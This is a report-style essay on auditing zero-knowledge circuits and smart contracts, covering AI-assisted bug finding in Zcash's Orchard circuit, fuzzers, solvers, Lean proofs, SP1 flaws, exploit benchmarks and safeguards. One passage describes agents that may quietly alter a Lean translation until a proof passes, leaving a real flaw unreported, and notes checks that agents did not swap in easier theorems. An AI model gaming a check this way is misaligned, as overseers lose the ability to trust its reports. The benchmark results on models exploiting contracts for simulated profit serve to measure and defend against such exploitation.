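The Orchard discovery is strong evidence that a model available in May 2026 could find a critical bug in a heavily reviewed production circuit when it had good tools and an expert in charge. The model could not have memorised the answer, as it might on a public benchmark, because nobody had published the flaw. The exploit worked under the network's real rules and ZODL's engineers confirmed the bug, so the evidence does not depend on the model's own output.

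The discovery is much weaker evidence of how often a model would find such a bug. If QuillAudits' figure describes four broad runs with one success, the Wilson interval for the chance of success per run is about 5% to 70%. A team that wanted a 95% chance of finding a similar bug would need 11 independent runs if each had a 25% chance of success, and 59 if each had a 5% chance.

The discovery provides even less information about precision, because the disclosure doesn't include the number of wrong leads Hornby's agents produced before the right one. He could probably reject many of them quickly because he knew the circuit so well. A team without such an expert might not have recognized the correct report among the wrong ones.

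## Checking circuits with fuzzers, solvers and machine-checked proofs

Repeated reviews by a model that find no bugs in a circuit make it less likely that one remains, but they can't rule one out. Conventional circuit tools check narrower properties than a model does, but some can check them for every possible input. Language models have also begun to write these tools, and even proofs that circuits are correct.

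### How the circuit tools work

Takahashi and colleagues describe a circuit from a published library that should shift a number x right by one bit, which means halving it and dropping any remainder. The developer's instructions compute the output y, and the circuit enforces two equations:

b = x − 2y

b·(1 − b) = 0

The second equation forces the remainder b to be 0 or 1. That would be enough with ordinary whole numbers, but not when the arithmetic wraps around at 11, as in the is-zero example. For x = 7, an honest prover gets y = 3 and b = 1, but y = 9 and b = 0 also satisfy both equations, because 7 − 18 is −11, which counts as zero. A dishonest prover can therefore get a proof accepted that half of 7 is 9.

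Circomspect looks for suspicious patterns in the source code. Circom has a kind of assignment that sets a value without adding an equation, and Circomspect warns about it wherever it appears. The warning would be right for the shift circuit but wrong for the correct is-zero circuit, which sets its helper value the same way, so a person has to check each case.

Picus uses a solver to search for an input with two different outputs that both satisfy the equations. For the shift circuit, the solver could return 3 and 9 for an input of 7. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the circuit allows at most one output for each input. This doesn't prove that the output is correct, so the faulty reward circuit that divides by a million would pass. The solver also often can't reach an answer for large circuits.

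An ordinary fuzzer varies only a program's inputs. zkFuzz also varies the instructions for computing the witness, much as a dishonest prover would. For example, it might replace a halving step with a constant, run the altered instructions on many inputs and check the results against the original equations. If the equations accept an output that the original instructions would not have produced, zkFuzz has found a soundness bug and can report the exact values that expose it.

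Random changes rarely satisfy every equation, so zkFuzz measures how close each attempt came. The score of an altered program P is

score(P) = minimum over the inputs tried of (sum of the errors in all equations)

zkFuzz combines the programs with the lowest scores and tries again. The full version, zkFuzz++, adds shortcuts for common mistakes. For example, a circuit may check a division y = a/c through the equation y·c = a, which holds for any y when a and c are both zero. zkFuzz++ looks for inputs that make both of them zero.

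### How many bugs each tool found

Takahashi and colleagues ran these tools on 452 real Circom circuits, with a limit of two hours per test, and checked the reported bugs by hand. The last column covers the 271 circuits with at least 100 constraints.

| Tool | Method | Bugs found, of 88 | False alarms | Bugs found in larger circuits, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circomspect | Patterns | 63 | 74 | 14 |
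| ZKAP | Patterns in a graph of the circuit | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Picus | Solver | 22 or 23 | 0 | 0 |
| ConsCS | Solver | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| zkFuzz++ | Fuzzing with shortcuts | 84 or 85 | 0 | 26 or 27 |

The solvers found nothing in the larger circuits. Their totals are also low because about 55% of the bugs involve inputs that crash the witness computation, which Picus and ConsCS don't check for. Picus found more than half of the roughly 39 remaining bugs, which are the kind it can find.

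The finding that zkFuzz++ raised no false alarms is credible because each report includes values that anyone can check. Its 96% recall is less credible because it was measured on the 88 bugs that at least one tool found, which leaves out any bug that every tool missed. Of the bugs that zkFuzz++ found, 59 were previously unknown (developers had confirmed 39 of these), so its own discoveries make up much of the list used to score it. It also found slightly fewer bugs than Circomspect in the 88 largest circuits (three or four of the six, against five), though Circomspect raised 27 false alarms on them.

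zkFuzz assumes that the developer's instructions are right. If the instructions and the equations contain the same mistake, they agree with each other and the fuzzer has nothing to report. zkFuzz++ also skips the standard is-zero circuit, because other researchers have proved it safe, so it would probably miss a faulty copy with the same name. And it works on Circom, with only a prototype for one other language, so it can't test halo2 circuits such as Orchard's.

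### What a model added to the fuzzer

*ZKCRAFT* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to this kind of search. Given one assignment from the circuit's instructions, the model generates five replacements, favouring extreme values such as zero. When the tool finds a bug, the model also writes a function that steers later inputs towards similar cases. An algebraic check determines whether something is a bug, so a bad replacement can waste time but shouldn't cause a false alarm.

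zkCraft's design is sensible, and its reported results look good. On zkFuzz's benchmark, zkCraft found all 88 bugs with its language model and an average of 84.6 without it, which suggests the model added three or four.

However, those results can't be taken at face value. The paper's averages and standard deviations for zkCraft without the model, given at four points in time, match to the second decimal those that Takahashi and colleagues published for zkFuzz++ without its zero-division shortcut. Four other columns in the same table match the zkFuzz paper in the same way, although they supposedly show zkCraft without quite different components. Two different programs with random starting points would not produce 20 identical results. The paper also gives zkCraft's total as 88 bugs in one table and 92 in another, and its results section includes the statement that the tables "must remain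 unchanged per your instruction", apparently a leftover from an editing request.

The table therefore doesn't measure the model's contribution, and someone else would need to confirm the 88. A fair test would run the same fuzzer with and without the model's suggestions, for the same length of time, on circuits that neither the model nor the fuzzer's developers had seen.

### Tools that agents built for the Miden review

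Trail of Bits used language models to prepare for its review of the Miden zkVM. Dahlgren explains that the firm had six months before the code was ready and used the time to have agents build a decompiler, a static analyser, support for code editors and a model of the virtual machine in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

Part of the review covered Miden's core library, which contains cryptographic routines written in a new assembly language. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there, so the code doesn't name the values it uses. Reviewers have to keep track of the stack in their heads. The decompiler turns this code into something closer to an ordinary program.

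Claude planned and wrote the decompiler, and Codex reviewed the code. After each new feature, agents decompiled a random set of procedures and compared the results with the originals, and every mistake became a test. Some procedures can't be decompiled reliably, for instance because two branches leave different numbers of values on the stack. So Trail of Bits limited the tool to code it could translate correctly, which is safer than showing a reviewer a plausible guess.

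The tools found a missing check on a value that the prover supplies. A dishonest prover could have exploited this flaw to forge signatures and steal from Miden's account holders. OpenVM and stwo-cairo had the same type of weakness. The Lean work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that cover a large part of the core library. These proofs assume that the Lean model behaves like the real machine.

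The advantage of having a model write an analyser, rather than review the code directly, is that people can test the analyser, correct it and run it on every procedure, and it gives the same answer each time. A working prototype of the editor support took a few days, but the decompiler took several months and more than 100 AI-written changes. Few clients can give an audit firm that much notice.

### What a Lean proof of a circuit establishes

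Lean checks every step of a proof with a small program called the kernel. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A reader should check for both before relying on a theorem.

For the is-zero circuit, soundness is a theorem about every possible choice of in, inv and out:

If out = 1 − in·inv and in·out = 0, then out = 1 when in = 0, and out = 0 otherwise.

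The theorem covers every value of inv, including any that a dishonest prover might supply. Without the second equation, a prover could pass off 5 as zero, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it.

Completeness is a separate theorem, which states that the honest choice of inv satisfies both equations for every input. zkSecurity's *Clean*, which presents a framework for writing and verifying circuits in Lean, also uses the is-zero circuit as its example. The proof of a larger circuit can build on the proofs of smaller ones.

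This goes further than Picus, because the theorem states that the output is correct as well as unique. The reward circuit would fail this check, since the only output it allows for an input of 1 is wrong. A Lean proof also covers the whole field, however large, while a fuzzer can test only a tiny part of it.

The theorem is about equations, so it doesn't by itself show that the proof system enforces them. Proving the equations alone would not have exposed the stwo-cairo flaw, which was in the verifier.

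### The proof behind Ironwood

The emergency repair corrected Zcash's Orchard circuit but did not rule out other missing equations. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reports that a replacement pool, Ironwood, went live on 28 July. Ironwood uses the repaired Orchard circuit with minor changes, and Zcash (2026) describes the circuit as "formally verified".

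The verification effort, led by a group called Project Tachyon, produced more than 2,700 theorems about balance integrity, which roughly means that nobody can create coins or spend the same coin twice. The proofs do not cover privacy, so a flaw that revealed who paid whom could still exist. The number of theorems matters much less than the final statement and its assumptions, because most theorems in a proof this large are intermediate steps.

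According to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026), Project Tachyon said that help from AI had cut such work from years to weeks. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) supports this. It describes a one-week engagement in June, with two consultants, that included a first Lean proof of the entire Action circuit, Orchard's main circuit. The proof, called clean-orchard, covers both soundness and completeness. It has no gaps and only one axiom, which states the number of points on the elliptic curve Orchard uses.

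According to CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs*, the developers concentrated on the specification because they thought undetectable counterfeiting bugs could exist only there. They argued that anyone could find a software bug later by replaying the blockchain's history.

That works if a node accepted an invalid proof, since corrected software would reject it, but not if the circuit is missing an equation, because a forged spend would pass the replay just as an honest one would. The argument therefore holds only if "the specification" includes the exact equations that the network uses. If the proof covers even slightly different equations, a flaw like the one Hornby found could remain.

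### A proof of the wrong circuit

clean-orchard had exactly this limitation. Orchard's circuit is written in Rust, and zkSecurity translated it into Lean by hand, with help from language models. The models had strong instructions to follow the source, but nothing enforced them. zkSecurity acknowledges that it could have proved a different circuit from the one Orchard uses.

One difference shows how this can hide a bug. Orchard uses a hash function called Sinsemilla, which turns a message into a point on an elliptic curve. For an empty message it should return a fixed point, but the Rust circuit fixes only one of the point's two coordinates. A dishonest prover can choose the other, as zkSecurity showed with a working demonstration. The bug doesn't affect Orchard, which never hashes an empty message, but it might affect another project that uses the same code.

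This flaw should have made it impossible to prove the hash circuit sound. But the Lean version the models wrote accepts only messages with at least one piece, so it doesn't have the flaw, and the proof succeeded.

Translation errors like this may be most likely where the original circuit has a bug. When a proof fails because the real circuit lacks an equation, an agent can report the flaw, but it is often easier to adjust the Lean version until the proof goes through. Lean will accept the adjusted proof because it can't compare the Lean version with the Rust code.

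People had also not written or reviewed all the specifications for the smaller circuits inside the Action circuit, though zkSecurity had helped to write and review the one for the Action circuit itself. zkSecurity still believes that its process would have exposed any soundness gap in the full Orchard circuit "with very high probability". This is plausible, because the final theorem depends on all the components working together. A direct test would be to restore the original Orchard flaw, have agents translate the circuit again and see how often the proof fails.

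An older project also shows that a serious flaw can remain despite a finished proof. oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* describes six gap-free collections of Lean proofs, from Orchard's elliptic curves up to its halo2 components. The proofs were already online when Hornby found the flaw. Either they didn't cover the faulty multiplication, or they covered a version or specification in which the fault didn't appear.

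### Tying the proof to the code

zkSecurity's report of 14 July describes work to remove both limitations. A program would check that the Lean circuit matches the real halo2 equations, and people would review the specifications at every level. Ironwood went live two weeks later. The Block's launch report calls the pool formally verified but doesn't mention whether that work was finished, so the launch alone doesn't show that the gaps are closed. Anyone relying on the proof should ask which software release it covers and how to repeat the comparison with the code. The minor changes to the circuit make this more important.

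Such a comparison is possible. A year before the launch, Nethermind's *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean* (2025) presented Halva, which automatically extracts the equations from halo2 circuits into Lean. *Grant Application*, a funding request on the Zcash forum, reports that Nethermind used Halva to find a soundness bug in a hash circuit that Scroll, a system for processing Ethereum transactions, was already using. This isn't a neutral account, because the applicant wanted money to apply the same method to Zcash, but it shows how extraction can expose bugs, since a proof about the circuit's actual equations fails if the circuit is wrong. Nethermind's *Formally Verifying Zero-Knowledge Circuits* describes a similar tool for Plonky3, another circuit framework, that doesn't require developers to change their code.

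Axiom has AI agents prove theorems about OpenVM's circuits, using equations extracted from the production code. A separate program checks that the agents proved the intended theorem and didn't replace it with an easier one. People still have to review the extraction and the specification, because the proof assistant's kernel checks neither.

The amount people need to review can be small compared with the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's main software library, down to its unmodified machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. This proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor works, which is still a lot to read carefully.

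Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes two proofs. The first is about a model of the balance checks on a blockchain, and the second shows that the real C++ function is equivalent to that model. Verification started before anyone wrote the code, so developers could correct the design early.

### StarkWare's proof of a privacy pool

StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) verifies a different part of a system, its rules. StarkWare modelled the rules of STRK20, a pool for private payments, in Lean as a set of states and permitted actions. More than 230 theorems cover every state that a sequence of valid actions can reach. Among other things, they establish that nobody can forge a balance or spend it twice, and that users can always spend what they have.

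Certora's contract prover can't express properties like the last one, but Lean can, so the proof rules out a design that locks up users' money.

But the theorems are about the design, and StarkWare notes that only a separate OpenZeppelin audit covers the contract that implements it. If the contract omitted one of the checks in the model, all 230 theorems would still hold, but users could lose money. StarkWare has also proved parts of the layers below, including how its provers turn a program's execution into equations. Its list of proofs doesn't include the part of the verifier where Axiom found the stwo-cairo flaw.

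Proofs tied to the source code also help when the code changes. StarkWare wrote in March that if a change breaks a proof, Lean identifies what no longer works. Such a proof of the stwo-cairo verifier would probably have failed on the day the flaw entered the code.

### Bugs outside the proof

In other verified software, the remaining bugs tend to be in parts the proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs to run. A second bug could make the program stop working. The proofs covered neither bug (jmason.ie, 2026). The fuzzer and Claude had great difficulty finding any others, so the verification did help considerably.

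In *Verified but Not Secure*, Haines and Rose (2026) found the same pattern in two thoroughly examined electronic voting systems. All ten weaknesses they identified were outside the audited core, and an attacker could exploit six of them. Most circuit proofs probably leave similar gaps, since they don't cover the code that passes values to the circuit. For example, no theorem about the circuit's equations would reveal one problem described in zkSecurity's Orchard audit. A wallet could approve a payment whose encrypted message didn't match the coin being sent, and the recipient might never be able to spend the coin.

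The specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in cryptographic code that the firm Cryspen had formally verified. Two were in the mathematical specification and one was in a proof described as complete in the documentation. The two firms were in a bitter public dispute, so the report gives only one side's account, but others can check errors this specific.

### How a proof compares with a model's review

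A proof and a model's review fail in quite different ways, and the conventional tools fall somewhere in between.

| Method | What a clean result rules out | What it assumes | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern checker (Circomspect) | Only the patterns it checks for | Bugs match a known pattern | The bug has no pattern, or a reviewer dismisses a true warning among the false ones |
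| Solver (Picus), if it finishes | Two outputs for the same input | The only permitted output is the right one | The output is unique but wrong |
| Fuzzer (zkFuzz) | Only the altered witnesses it tried | The developer's instructions are correct | It never tries the right values, or the instructions and equations share a mistake |
| Lean proof | Every violation of the specification, in the Lean version of the circuit | The specification, the translation and the proof system are right | The specification is too weak, or the Lean circuit differs from the real one |
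| Language model's review | Nothing for certain | The model would have noticed a bug | It misreads the code or calls a faulty part safe |

The assumptions behind a proof are written down, so a reviewer can check them by reading the specification, looking for axioms and asking how the circuit was translated into Lean. If the assumptions hold, the proof rules out a whole class of bugs, and even a better model won't find one of that class. A model's clean review comes with no comparable assumptions to check. A reviewer can read the model's reasoning, but this won't reveal a bug that the model never considered.

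One advantage of a model is that it can find problems outside the specification. In the Orchard audit, zkao flagged the same empty-message flaw that the Lean version had hidden, as well as a multiplication component that a developer could easily misuse. The component multiplies a point by a number, but when two multiplications are meant to share that number, it doesn't force them to use the same value. Orchard never needs the values to match, so a proof of its circuit doesn't need to cover this. Neither finding was a bug in Orchard, but both matter to anyone who reuses the code.

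People have to check whether a bug reported by a model is real, as Chaliasos and Pham did with the OpenVM bug, whereas Lean's kernel checks a finished proof without an expert. A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret, because the circuit may be faulty, the specification may be wrong, or the agent may have failed to find a proof.

For a circuit that protects a lot of money, it makes sense to use both a Lean proof and a language model, and to have the model check the parts of the proof that Lean can't. GPT-5 found a dozen formal contract properties that didn't match their English descriptions in audit reports. Comparing a Lean circuit with its Rust source is a similar task, and much narrower than searching the whole codebase for soundness bugs. A model asked to list every difference might well have noticed that the Lean messages could never be empty. It could also miss a difference, so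 where an extraction tool exists, a team should use it for the comparison and use the model to question the specification.

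## Deciding how much value may rest on an audit

Model reviews, static analysers and even Lean proofs can all miss a serious bug. Anyone deciding how much money a contract may hold therefore has to estimate how likely a missed bug is and how much a thief could take. Teams often pay for another review to reduce that likelihood, but it can help less than they expect.

### Why a second clean audit adds less than it seems

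Suppose each of two reviews misses half of all bugs. If their misses are independent, the second review catches half of the bugs the first one missed, so together they miss 25%.

Now suppose a third of the bugs are invisible to both reviews, and each review misses a quarter of the rest. Each still misses half of all bugs, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, so a benchmark would give it the same score as before. But together they miss

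1/3 + 2/3 × (1/4)² = 37.5%

More generally, if a share u of the bugs is invisible to every review and each review independently misses a share m of the rest, then n reviews together miss

u + (1 − u)mⁿ

| Number of reviews | Bugs missed by all, if independent | Bugs missed by all, if a third are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 33.4% |

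Reviewers can miss the same bugs because they use the same model, trust the same mistaken documentation or leave the same code out of scope. In practice, misses do seem to overlap. Peng and colleagues ran eight configurations on 22 recent attacks, and all eight missed the same four bugs. If the misses had been independent, only about one bug would have escaped all eight, even with every configuration as weak as the worst one. People and models probably share fewer misses, since in Dedaub's test each found many bugs that the other missed.

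SP1, a zkVM from Succinct, has been through several kinds of review. GitLab's advisory database describes a flag in one of SP1's verifiers that was under-constrained before version 4.0.0, although auditors had reviewed that code for version 3.0.0. Three outside teams found the flaw, as did Succinct. In LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM*, the same three teams describe two bugs that a prover could combine to make false proofs. A Code4rena audit contest (2025) then covered 42,043 lines of Succinct's code and found one high-severity bug and seven medium-severity bugs.

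Two more soundness flaws, both in SP1 version 6, became known in 2026. OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) describes the first, which could let one SP1 verifier accept a proof built on another proof that a second SP1 verifier would have rejected. Wiz's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) reports that it was found through a bug bounty.

The second flaw was in the native verifier of releases 6.0.0 to 6.8.0. According to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026), a dishonest prover could declare dimensions that didn't match the data in the proof, and the verifier might then approve an invalid computation. The researcher Vitalis Salis reported it through another bounty, and Succinct published a high-severity advisory on 11 October. Succinct had identified only one affected deployment, its own prover network, which accepted proofs from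 outsiders.

The contest may not have covered the code that later failed, and a project that pays people to search for bugs will naturally report more of them than one that doesn't. Still, no finished review in this history would have justified assuming that SP1 was free of soundness bugs.

### False proofs outside cryptocurrency

In March 2026, Google announced a quantum algorithm that could break a common kind of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had thought necessary. *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* (Bischoff, 2026) describes how Google kept the algorithm secret to prevent misuse and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had such an algorithm.

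Google wrote a program that simulated a secret quantum circuit (a sequence of quantum operations, unrelated to proof circuits) on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources the circuit used. Google then used SP1 to prove that the program had run correctly.

In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presented a forged proof of a better result than Google's, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive on quantum hardware. Google's two circuits needed at least 1,175 qubits and more than two million Toffoli gates. Google's unpatched verifier accepted the forgery.

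SP1 had correctly proved what the program did, but the program was faulty. One flaw let a resource-intensive operation go uncounted, and another let the circuit do things that no quantum computer can. Google had switched off some memory checks in the program, presumably because every extra check adds to the computation needed to produce a proof. A perfect audit of SP1 would have found neither flaw. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits stresses that the scientific claims are unaffected.

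Eight months earlier, the same firm had reviewed Longfellow, Google's software for proving facts from an identity document without showing it. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) lists 13 issues from 4.6 weeks of work. Two were rated high severity: one allowed someone to bypass the check on a document's attributes, and the other was a missing check on which circuit the software had loaded. A low-severity issue could leak private values through timing.

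zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* notes that Google is building zero-knowledge proofs into consumer products for tasks such as age checks. If such a system accepts a false proof, a child might pass as an adult, and no account balance would change to reveal the error. A team can't limit this damage by capping the money at stake, so it has to choose which decisions should rest on the proof alone.

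### Losses from deployed systems

The first two known exploits of live proof systems happened in February 2026. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that the developers of a lottery called Foom and a privacy pool called Veil had both skipped the last step in generating the parameters for their verifiers, so anyone could forge a proof, however good the circuit was. White-hat hackers moved about $1.4 million out of Foom before a thief could, but an attacker emptied Veil of 2.9 ether, worth about $5,000.

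zkSecurity admits that this could have happened to a project it had audited, because clients often leave deployment out of the scope and don't share it with the auditors. A clean report on the source code says nothing about a verifier set up incorrectly afterwards.

In June, a missing equation in a circuit caused a larger loss in an old payments product from Aztec Labs. To withdraw money, users had to prove that they owned funds in a private ledger. The circuit received a fingerprint of that ledger in two places but, according to BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026), never required the two to match. An attacker used this gap to prove ownership of funds in a made-up ledger and withdrew about $2.2 million.

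Aztec Labs could do nothing about the bug. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* reports that the company had retired the product in 2022 and given up its last administrative powers in April 2024, after reminding users for a year to withdraw. The developers had removed the faulty circuit from their code years earlier, but the verifier on the blockchain still accepted proofs made with it. An audit of only the current code would therefore have missed the bug.

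Three days before that theft, another retired Aztec product, Aztec Connect, lost a similar amount because its contract and its proof differed on which transactions to process.

None of these cases is known to have involved AI. Trail of Bits doesn't mention AI in its account of the forged Google proof or its summary of the Longfellow review, and it is unclear from the published reports whether Salis, the white-hat hackers or the attackers used it.

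### What attackers can do with the same models

Smart contracts make it easy to measure how much AI could steal, because researchers can run an attack on a private copy of a blockchain and count the proceeds. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built a benchmark called SCONE-bench from contracts that attackers had exploited. They also ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws.

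On 3 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found the same two new flaws. Exploiting them earned $3,694 in simulation, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476. A white-hat hacker soon rescued the money in one contract. Four days after the models found the flaw in the other, an attacker took about $1,000 from that contract.

The scan made a profit of only $218, before paying anyone to run it. An attacker who pays c to scan each contract and can exploit a share p of them breaks even when the average vulnerable contract yields

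c/p

Here c was $1.22 and p was 2 in 2,849, so the break-even amount is about $1,740. Two successes are too few to estimate p precisely. Its Wilson interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.26%, so the break-even amount could be anywhere from roughly $500 to $6,000. Many contracts hold far more than even the upper figure, so a team should assume that attackers will scan any contract that holds a lot of money, probably again with each new model.

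*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training cutoffs. Given eight attempts at each contract, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The paper also estimates that simulated proceeds have been doubling every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5.

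That rate is a poor guide to the risk for any one project. In the earlier test on contracts exploited after the training cutoffs, two contracts accounted for 92% of the proceeds, so exploiting one high-value contract can sharply raise the total. Since every contract in the newer test was known to be exploitable, succeeding on all 12 doesn't mean the model could steal from any contract it was given.

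### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* argues that most attackers adapt to new tools faster than most defenders. An attacker can also confirm a bug by checking whether the exploit makes money, while a defender has to sort the real reports from the false ones. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) adds that anyone can copy a public contract and ask a model for its flaws. Developers who have already reviewed the code with a model don't cancel that advantage.

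Many defenders also can't repair what they find. Of the 541 attacks in *CyberChainBench*, 388 hit contracts whose code nobody could replace. The benchmark tested patching on 94 of the others. The best overall agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, blocked the original attack in 48% of them but did so without breaking legitimate transactions in only 23%. (GPT-5.2 did much better at patching on EVMbench when it had a hint, but EVMbench doesn't replay a live contract's past transactions.)

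Crime figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The security firm CertiK, cited in an article carried by LCX, counted 73 incidents in the first half of 2026 where the exploited code had been live for at least a year, compared with 45 in all of 2025. zkSecurity cites another firm's monthly count of hacks, which rose from 16 in January to a record 50 in August, although losses in August were about half of July's.

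An auditor at the firm Hacken told DL News that identical attempts on many contracts at once were consistent with automation. But ordinary scripts can also make such attempts, and CertiK's Natalie Newson says it can be difficult to prove that an attacker used AI. Hacks could also be increasing because more contracts are worth attacking.

Defenders have the advantage of being able to scan the code before anyone else sees it and knowing what it is supposed to do. That knowledge matters, since Claude Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many logic bugs when it knew which rule the code broke. A fixed bug also stays fixed unless a later change reintroduces it, so a team that stops changing its code could in principle fix every serious bug. Xiao and colleagues conclude that developers should use the same agents as attackers to find and patch flaws first.

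Whether new models help attackers or defenders more probably depends on the contract. A funded team can check its unreleased code with every new model before attackers can read it. An old contract that still holds money and can't be changed becomes more dangerous with every new model, because only an attacker can act on what the model finds.

### What helps after an audit has failed

| Safeguard | What it does when a bug remains | Main cost |
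|---|---|---|
| Value cap | Limits how much one bug can lose | Turns away deposits and the fees they would earn |
| Delayed withdrawals | Give someone time to notice a theft | Users wait for their money, and someone has to keep watch |
| Power to pause or upgrade | Lets a team stop a theft or repair the code | Users must trust the people who hold the power and their keys |
| Turnstile accounting | Keeps forged coins in one pool from inflating the whole currency | Amounts entering and leaving are public, and the pool's users bear any shortfall |
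| Second proof system | Rejects a false proof that only one system accepts | More computing, and honest withdrawals stop if one system fails |
| Bounty | Pays people to report the bug | The rewards, plus time to check reports |
| Repeated scans | May find the bug before an attacker does | Model fees, plus time to check new findings |

A **value cap** limits the loss even if nobody notices the attack. Xiao and colleagues found that the proceeds of an exploit depended mainly on how much the contract held, which a cap limits directly, and hardly at all on how complex the code was. The cap has to cover everything that shares the code, because splitting the money across several copies of a contract doesn't limit the loss in the same way. On one benchmark problem, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many places that had the same flaw.

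**Delays** are useful only if someone is watching and can act. Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* says its monitoring product spotted preparations for the Aztec Connect theft six minutes before it happened. According to Rekt's *Aztec Connect*, Aztec Labs noticed the theft within four minutes. Neither detection prevented the loss, because the theft took a single transaction and nobody had the power to stop it.

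The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes to respond. After Hornby's agent flagged the Orchard flaw, Zcash needed more than three days to suspend the pool, so a one-day withdrawal delay would have been too short. Delays don't help against counterfeiting that leaves no visible trace, as in Orchard, because there is nothing to notice during the delay.

**Upgrade powers** affected the outcome in several of these cases. Zcash could replace its circuit, and zkSecurity mentions that developers responded to a 2025 soundness flaw in software for private transfers on the Solana blockchain by pausing the affected parts. Aztec could do neither because it had given up its upgrade powers. It gave them up because anyone who can replace a contract's code can also replace it with code that steals the money. Anyone who steals their keys can do the same, and stolen keys are a major cause of losses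 in Beyer's data.

Users must trust the people who hold these powers in another way when a flaw has to stay secret. *The infinite inflation glitch* describes an older Zcash flaw that would also have allowed counterfeiting. A few employees discussed it privately for months until a planned upgrade removed it in October 2018, and the public learned of it in February 2019. Secrecy was sensible because an announcement would have alerted attackers before the repair. But until the upgrade, users relied on those employees not to exploit the flaw or let it leak.

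Limiting what a key can do reduces how much users must trust its holder. Someone whose key can only pause a contract can't steal the money, but can lock up everyone's funds. A team can also delay ordinary upgrades by several days, so that users who dislike a change can leave first, and keep an immediate pause for emergencies. Leftover powers also need attention. Rekt reports that when Aztec Labs closed the old product, a well-known developer test account ended up as an authorised operator, and a second person used it to take the last 0.76 ether.

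**Turnstile accounting** also works when nobody notices the attack, but the Orchard case showed that it protects people outside the pool more than those in it.

A **second proof system** would have helped with some of the SP1 flaws. In the April case, one SP1 verifier rejected something that another accepted. The October flaw affected the native verifier but not the Groth16 and Plonk verifiers, which check proofs in other formats. These verifiers belong to the same project, and two systems from different teams would probably share fewer mistakes. No second system would have rejected every forgery of Google's result, because one of the flaws was an error in the program's logic, and any system that ran the program correctly would have repeated it. The formula for combined reviews applies here too, with the shared program as part of u.

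**Bounties** led to the discovery of both 2026 bugs in SP1, but Foom's bounty, offering about $500,000, had been open for eight months before anyone reported a fairly simple mistake. A bounty also only helps if someone can act on the report. According to Rekt, when an honest researcher finds a flaw in a contract that nobody controls, publishing it alerts thieves, rescuing the money on their own is legally risky, and staying silent leaves the flaw for the next person to find.

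**Repeated scans** with the same model can find bugs that a single run misses by chance. zkSecurity's *zkao* cites a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 found a known bug in the Linux kernel in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, 36 independent runs would have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. More runs reduce mⁿ but not u, the share of bugs the model can't find at all. A new model may reduce u, as seems to have happened when Claude Opus 4.8 found the Orchard flaw the day after the model's release.

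zkSecurity goes further and calls a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed. The firm sells both audits and continuous scanning, and the claim is too strong, because the bugs that the old audit removed are still gone. As evidence that nothing remains, though, an audit does lose value as attackers' tools improve. The new scans should also cover what is actually on the blockchain, including the verifier's parameters. zkSecurity says that a very simple prompt detects the mistake behind the Foom and Veil exploits, and scanning the current source code wouldn't have exposed the Aztec flaw.

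Safeguards are also code, so they can contain bugs too. Aztec's faulty circuit was part of an "escape hatch", a feature meant to let users withdraw their money if the operator disappeared.

### From the odds to a limit

Suppose a team estimates a 30% chance that its code has a serious bug, and then two reviews find nothing. Each review misses half of all serious bugs. If the misses are independent, the chance that a bug remains falls to about 10%. If a third of these bugs are undetectable by either review, and each review still misses half overall, the chance falls only to about 14%.

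Call this chance q, let a be the chance that an attacker exploits the bug before someone repairs it, and let s be the share of the money that the safeguards would save. With V in the contract, the expected loss is

V × q × a × (1 − s)

If the team can accept an expected loss of $100,000 and sets a at 50%, the limits on V are as follows.

| What the team has | Limit on V |
|---|---|
| Two reviews with independent misses | $2.1 million |
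| Two reviews with a shared blind spot | $1.4 million |
| Three reviews with the same blind spot | $1.6 million |
| Two reviews with a shared blind spot, plus safeguards that save 80% of the money | $7.2 million |

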